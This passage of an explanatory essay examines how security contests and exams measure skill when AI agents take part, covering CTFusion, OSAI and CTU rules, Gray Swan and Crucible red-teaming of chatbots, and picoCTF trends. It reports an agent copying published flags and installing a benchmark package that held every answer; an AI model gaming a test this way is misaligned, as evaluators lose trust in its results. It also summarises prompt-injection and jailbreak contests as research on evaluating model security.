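An eight-task test would therefore have had a reliability of about 0.65 for the machinist's mates and 0.52 for the riflemen. These figures don't transfer directly to security testers, but OSAI has only eight scored machines, and they include AI and traditional targets that require different knowledge.

Pupils' results varied considerably even across six similar tasks, all versions of one puzzle in which they connected a circuit to a closed box to work out what was inside. So two exam versions built to the same plan may still rank candidates differently.

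Scores vary with the day as well as the task. Twenty-six pupils did two experiments in May and again in October, and the largest part of the variation (59 per cent) came from pupils who improved on one experiment and not the other. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later article, discusses an objection to the 1993 conclusion. Most people had done each task only once, so an apparent weakness at a task could have been a bad moment. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, but under either one, a single performance on a single task is weak evidence about a person.

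Marks for pupils' notebooks, in which they recorded what they did, agreed well with marks from observers who had watched them (correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on two experiments). This is encouraging for exams with written reports, because a good record of the work may be a reasonable substitute for watching it. Short written questions agreed much less well with observed performance, so a written test of knowledge is not a reasonable substitute.

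AI agents can be just as uneven from one contest to the next. Lee and colleagues entered agents in live contests. At CubeCTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the D-CIPHER harness would have come 90th of 1,059 teams, ahead of GPT-4.1 in the EnIGMA harness at 163rd. At SekaiCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA came 651st of 2,239 and the Claude agent did not place. CubeCTF had only 16 tasks, so one or two solves could change the order.

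### Tasks that someone has already solved

Contest players often publish their solutions. A person or model that has seen the solution to a task can then solve it by recall, so the score no longer predicts results on new tasks. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents on tasks with no published solutions yet.

CTFusion enters a contest as a single team and places a relay between the agents and the contest's server. Each agent sees only its own progress, so a task that one agent has solved still looks unsolved to the others. The relay passes on only the first correct flag for each task, and the agents together take one place on the scoreboard. The researchers tested six agents, combining three models with two harnesses, in five contests in 2025. Each agent had up to three tries per task, at about $3 per try.

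All six combinations did worse in the live contests than on the older, published tasks in NYU CTF Bench. The table gives the average over both harnesses.

| Model | Live contests | Older published tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 11.4% |

The models ranked in the same order in both columns, so the old tasks may still have been adequate for ranking them, but those tasks were a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed on new ones.

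Prior exposure may explain only part of the gap, since the live tasks may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of exposure by telling agents not to use anything they already knew about a task. Two models then solved 35 of 360 tasks instead of 49. The drop suggests that exposure had helped, but the researchers also told the agents to rely only on their own reasoning, which may have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge.

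The evidence of copying is more direct. An agent with web search tried 71 times to use published answers, copying the flag itself in 63 cases and reading a solution in 8. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. Human players also search the web for techniques, so banning search would make the test less realistic. If the tasks are new, an agent can search without finding a published answer.

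The agents' low live scores are out of date. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied in 2026, which also used new puzzles, the best agent scored high enough for second place. But the problem that CTFusion addresses remains, because newer models may have learned from more published solutions.

Nobody can repeat a live contest. The time limit prevented Lee's team from running the agents often enough to calculate confidence intervals, and once players publish their solutions, the tasks are no longer new. Old tasks can also stop working. The researchers had to repair, exclude or check 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, mostly because files were missing or addresses no longer worked. They recommend relying mainly on live tests and supplementing them with fixed ones.

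### Results at work

Employers already treat contests as a guide to ability. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook all organise them to find and recruit people. In *Beyond the Classroom* (2025), Manson, Zantua and Fowler conclude that competitions help students market themselves to employers. Neither finding shows whether people who do well in contests also do well at work.

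No published study appears to link a rank in an AI security contest, or a certificate such as OSAI or COAE, to job performance. The certificates are too new for a long-term study. Such studies also seem to be missing for security in general, even though contests and practical exams have been common there for years.

The nearest evidence concerns written tests. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) describes a multiple-choice test of computer knowledge and reasoning that the Swedish armed forces use to choose conscripts for cyber defence. After a correction for the narrow range of ability among those selected, the general enlistment test accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in course marks among the 27 who completed the training. Adding the cyber test raised this to 34 per cent. The conscripts took the cyber test again before they graduated, and the correlation between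 their two scores was 0.60. Some of the change may be due to what they had learned between the tests. The sample is small, and course marks do not measure job performance.

The same article cites a 2019 study by Dreibelbis that did use ratings from superiors, for 139 people working in cybersecurity. Willingness to learn, conscientiousness and problem-solving ability each had a correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with them. Employers had presumably already rejected applicants who knew too little, and a superior may notice reliability more easily than technical skill, so the result does not show that knowledge is useless. But it is a reason not to assume that the person with the most flags will be the best employee.

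The argument for practical exams is better, because an exam with a report looks much like a work sample, in which applicants do part of the job. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of research on many occupations found that work samples were among the best predictors of performance ratings, with a correlation of 0.54. Whether a practical exam predicts as well depends on how closely its tasks match the job, and contests may match less closely. *On the Requirements for Serious Games geared towards Software Developers* (2021) cites a 2014 paper which concluded that many contests test very obscure knowledge. It also cites early results from 2018 in which hacking contests improved software developers' security thinking and team communication, so taking part may be useful even if the ranking predicts little.

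The telephone company could collect better evidence itself by recording applicants' exam scores and later having someone who doesn't know the scores assess the work of the people it hires. It would have to hire some people with low scores, because comparing only top scorers could not show whether low scorers do worse work.

### Who enters and what the prizes reward

Contestants are volunteers, so they are not a representative sample of security workers or real attackers. Tang and colleagues found that eight of the ten highest scorers in their contest had, by their own account, attended two or fewer earlier contests, and four of them had attended none, so a high score did not require much contest experience. Seven of the eight reported at least intermediate knowledge of the field. One player earned 60 per cent of a three-person team's points, so a team's rank may be a poor measure of an individual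 member's ability.

A few people can also dominate the results when a contest is used to assess the target. Some 464 people took part in the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the researchers warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. They identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. Without those four participants, the models might have looked safer.

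To spread attackers across the models, the organisers gave the models different random names for each participant and selected one at random at the start. Most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers. The researchers found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate, which makes it less likely that the models' ranking merely reflects where people chose to spend their time.

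Prizes also affect where contestants put their effort. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and another contestant could take over the prize with a shorter one. This gave people a reason to keep working on targets they had already broken, so the share of successful submissions is a poor estimate of how hard the first break was. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid for the total number of breaks, for speed and for being first, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Prizes for total breaks encourage people to reuse an attack on every target where it works, while prizes for first breaks encourage them to try targets that nobody has beaten.

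Timing can also distort the comparison. OpenAI's o3 joined that contest late, after participants had spent weeks improving their attacks, and the researchers caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The same could happen from one round to the next. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Regular participants have had most of a year to practise, so a model that enters now may face more experienced attackers than an equally secure model did in the first round.

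## What does a score mean when the candidate works with AI?

Exam rules on AI differ depending on what the score is for. A security tester at the telephone company will probably use AI at work, so the company may want to know how well she does with AI. A university wants to know what a student has learned, which is harder to see if an AI did the work.

### Two exam rules

OffSec says it designed the OSAI exam "to be completed with the active use of AI". It encourages candidates to use AI at every stage of the attack and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely challenging.

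The Czech Technical University (CTU) has a stricter rule for its 2026 security exam, a two-hour test with flags. According to CTU's *Exams*, students may ask a language model for help but may not have it solve a task for them. Those who use one must include their prompts and the model's replies in their report, explain how they interpreted the replies, and show that they understand what any suggested code does. Students earn no points for a flag they submit without an explanation.

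OffSec's rule keeps its exam a test of breaking into a company's systems with the tools a professional would use, while CTU's rule keeps its exam a test of the student's own understanding. A candidate who lets an AI agent do nearly everything, and documents it well, could deserve to pass OffSec's exam and fail CTU's.

Each rule has a weakness. An OSAI pass doesn't show how much of the work the candidate did. The same machines will also become easier to break into as AI improves, so a pass in 2028 may require less skill than one in 2026. At CTU, a student could leave an exchange with the AI out of her report or have it write the explanation too. The exam's theoretical discussion of three to five minutes would be a better check, but students who are confident of their points may skip it.

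### Scripted attacks on chatbots

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, the platform that supplied AIRTBench's challenges. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges that targeted a language model. Users could type messages on a web page or write a program to send them.

The researchers counted each combination of a user and a challenge as one case. Users solved 47.6 per cent of the cases where they worked only by hand and 69.5 per cent of the 347 cases where they used automation. Of those 347, they solved 76.9 per cent of the 160 where they used only automation and 63.1 per cent of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

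"Automated" here means scripted, and a script need not involve AI. The researchers inferred automation from users' behaviour, labelling a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A statistical classifier and two language models helped them sort the less obvious sessions. A user who got ideas from ChatGPT and typed them in herself would therefore probably count as manual. The study is evidence about the value of scripts, and only indirectly about the value of AI.

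Persistence may explain much of the difference. A user who lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure, whereas someone who has written a program is already committed to the challenge. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. About 2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, and if every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would be

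1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15 per cent

in 8 attempts and almost 100 per cent in 472. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, but the example shows that sheer volume could produce a large advantage.

Users also chose when to automate. Few would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was more common on hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues think this may exaggerate the benefit of automation. It could also hide part of the benefit, since hard challenges lower anyone's success rate. Users' preference for automating hard challenges also helps explain why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones took 11.6.

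Single challenges often have too few users for a reliable comparison of automated and manual attackers. On Turtle, 75 per cent of automated attackers succeeded (about three users out of four), compared with 8 per cent of manual ones (about seven out of 83).

### Working with an AI assistant

In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, the organisers gave participants an AI assistant and recorded how they used it. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The 17 challenges covered general security, such as code-breaking and web attacks.

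Before the contest, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the AI to solve it. They typically ran a suggested command and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought that such users were merely passing messages between the AI and the computer. A flag captured this way is much stronger evidence of the AI's ability than of the person's.

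Skill in using the assistant still made a difference. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. Novices also received 91 per cent of the safety refusals, often because they had worded a legitimate request badly. Of the participants who knew little about security, 64 per cent of those with AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 per cent of those without it solved at most one challenge.

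The study gives only limited evidence that the contest measured skill with AI as much as knowledge of security. The researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which partly reflects security skill. The groups were also small, and participants rated their own knowledge. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show how much the assistant raised anyone's score.

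A comparison with agents working alone gives a better idea of what a person adds. The best agent scored 4,900 points by itself. Its developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. In one case, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, and a person told it to examine the program's code instead. With this help, the agent solved two more challenges and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. The help therefore added 800 points, but it came from experts who knew the agent well and knew which challenges it had failed.

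An exam company could use the same method. Suppose an AI agent working alone earns 60 of OSAI's 100 points. A candidate who passes with 75 may have added only one machine to what the agent could do alone. If the agent alone earns 15 points, the candidate probably contributed most of the result. OffSec's exam guide gives no baseline for an agent working alone, and a single baseline would not cover every candidate's tools. In Tang's contest, agents using the same model solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges, depending on the harness.

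### Teams with and without AI

Hack The Box compared AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same challenges in its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the results, which the company published in August 2026. Across the whole field, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5 per cent the ratio was 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams, but a human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

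The comparison of 36 with 32 involves just two teams, so the ratios, which describe groups, are more useful to an employer who wants to know whether AI would help a typical team. The ratios may still overstate or understate the effect of AI, because the summary mentions no random assignment and the two groups may have differed in skill. The models are also more than a year old.

A later Hack The Box event shows how hard it is to separate skill from AI use. In 2026, 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100, which leaves only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th. Agents may have helped the leading teams, or leading teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused the high ranks. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of all flags, but this excludes any flags that people obtained with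 AI and submitted from their own accounts.

### Sorting entries by autonomy

Xi and colleagues propose that contests classify each entry by how independently the AI worked and require a record that others can check. They used this system in the 2025 LLM contest at CSAW, the student-run security event. The table shows the three levels and the results in the standard track, which had 16 challenges.

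| Level | Who decides what to do | Required record | Teams | Average solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person, in conversation with the AI | The full conversation and a short report | 17 | 2.7 |
| Autonomous | The agent; people only start, stop or monitor it | The agent's log, code and data | 2 | 5.5 |
| Hybrid | Both, with each handover marked | The conversation, the agent's log and the code | 3 | 7.7 |

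The record was essential in this contest because teams could have copied the correct flags, which the organisers had included in the files so that teams could verify their solutions. The organisers therefore checked whether each flag followed from the steps in the record, and gave no credit for a correct answer without an explanation.

The averages suggest that more autonomous systems solve more challenges, but they are weak evidence because only five teams were in the two higher levels. Teams chose their own level, and those able to build an agent may have been stronger to begin with. The averages also leave out the 16 of 38 teams that submitted no valid solution.

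The system allows a fairer comparison, since a person who consults a chatbot no longer competes directly with an agent that runs all night. But it does not fully separate the person's contribution from the AI's, and two teams at the same level may use models of very different quality.

Teams supply their own records, so the organisers have to trust that these are complete. Tang's assistant saved every conversation on the organisers' system. Those records are harder to falsify, but a contestant could still have consulted another AI on her phone. Organisers of an online contest would therefore find it difficult to add a level for people working without AI, because an empty log doesn't prove that a contestant used none.

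### Have agents made these contests obsolete?

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues argue in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that Jeopardy contests are now a "solved game" for a well-built agent and mainly measure computing speed. Their employer, Alias Robotics, builds and sells such an agent, CAI, and entered it in five contests in 2025. At NeuroGrid it captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. In a contest on industrial systems with more than 1,200 teams, it led after seven hours and solved 32 of 34 challenges.

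These results are impressive, but the paper exaggerates some of them. CAI finished sixth in the industrial contest. Alias stopped it halfway through the 48 hours, but it had already gone more than three hours without scoring. The paper also says that human teams needed over 24 hours to reach a score that CAI reached in 64 minutes at NeuroGrid, but its own description of the event attributes those 24 hours to a rival in a field of 155 AI teams. Hack The Box's comparison shows that a human-only team solved every challenge in the same set.

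Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that their agent still fails to solve roughly the last 5 per cent of challenges, and that winning contests does not guarantee good results in real security work. The second concession supports their main point in one respect, because if an agent can win without being good at the job, a win is also weaker evidence that a person is good at it.

Stronger evidence comes from picoCTF, an educational contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares six years of its results. In 2026 the contest had 14,286 participants, and each of the top 50 teams solved every challenge.

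| | 2021 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71 to 92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |
| Median time until someone first solved a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Solve rate on hard challenges, all teams | 5 to 7% | Over 18% |

Only finishing time separated the top 50 teams, so their scores did not show which was best. Scores still varied lower in the table because most teams did not solve most of the hard challenges. The data do not show who used AI, but Kearns and colleagues consider AI use the most plausible cause of the change because the change was so large and sudden, although differences between each year's challenges may also have contributed.

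The same records show why rank has become a poor measure of progress. Before AI tools were common, 84 per cent of players who returned for another year improved their position relative to the field, but only 41 per cent have done so since 2023. A returning player may have learned a lot and still fallen behind newcomers with better tools.

kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a leading international team, explains how this happens in open online contests. A team can automatically start one agent for each challenge, let the agents clear the easy and medium ones, and save its people for whatever remains. The ranking then depends partly on how much a team can spend on AI. The essay compares this to letting chess players consult a computer during a match, when chess allows computers only for training and analysis. It is one player's opinion, but it fits the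 picoCTF results.

### New tasks, rules and purposes

Some organisers and sponsors think contests can adapt. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), OtterSec agrees that Jeopardy rankings increasingly measure spending on AI, and it now sponsors fewer such contests. It is funding new formats with finer measurement, whose rankings would still be meaningful if everyone used AI.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would switch to attack-and-defence, because teams have to respond to opponents who change their behaviour. OtterSec disagrees that this alone is the answer. Alias's own benchmark found that agents currently do worse in that format, but the format rewards fast attacks and repairs, which should suit agents as they improve.

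Tang and colleagues suggest challenges that require extensive interaction with a changing system, such as a web session with many steps, because agents often failed at these. This may not work for long. The two agents with restricted tools solved neither of the contest's web challenges, but the best agent, which used the same model with better tools, solved both. Agents have also made progress on harder targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that tests general intrusion rather than attacks on LLM applications. kabir.au adds that challenges built to defeat AI often become tedious guesswork for people.

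Organisers can also ban AI. A ban is almost impossible to enforce in an open online contest, as kabir.au points out, but organisers of a supervised event could check contestants' screens. Such an event would again measure how people perform without AI, though it would have fewer participants and employers would learn less from it about how contestants work with their usual tools.

Contests on LLM applications may age differently from these general ones. Better AI makes a puzzle about an old encryption method easier to solve, but it may also make a chatbot harder to attack if the chatbot is built on a newer model. Organisers can change the target as well as the rules, so contestants won't necessarily all reach the maximum score as attackers improve.

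A contest may also serve purposes other than ranking people. Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (2026) describes capture the flag as becoming a benchmark for the AI era, which would benefit the company because it runs such events. For teaching, Tang and colleagues propose a separate division in which an AI assistant asks students for their own hypothesis before giving a hint, and gives less help as they improve. They cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped beginners fix programming errors, but the advantage disappeared once the hints stopped. Teachers therefore need to test students without the assistant at some point to find out what they have learned.
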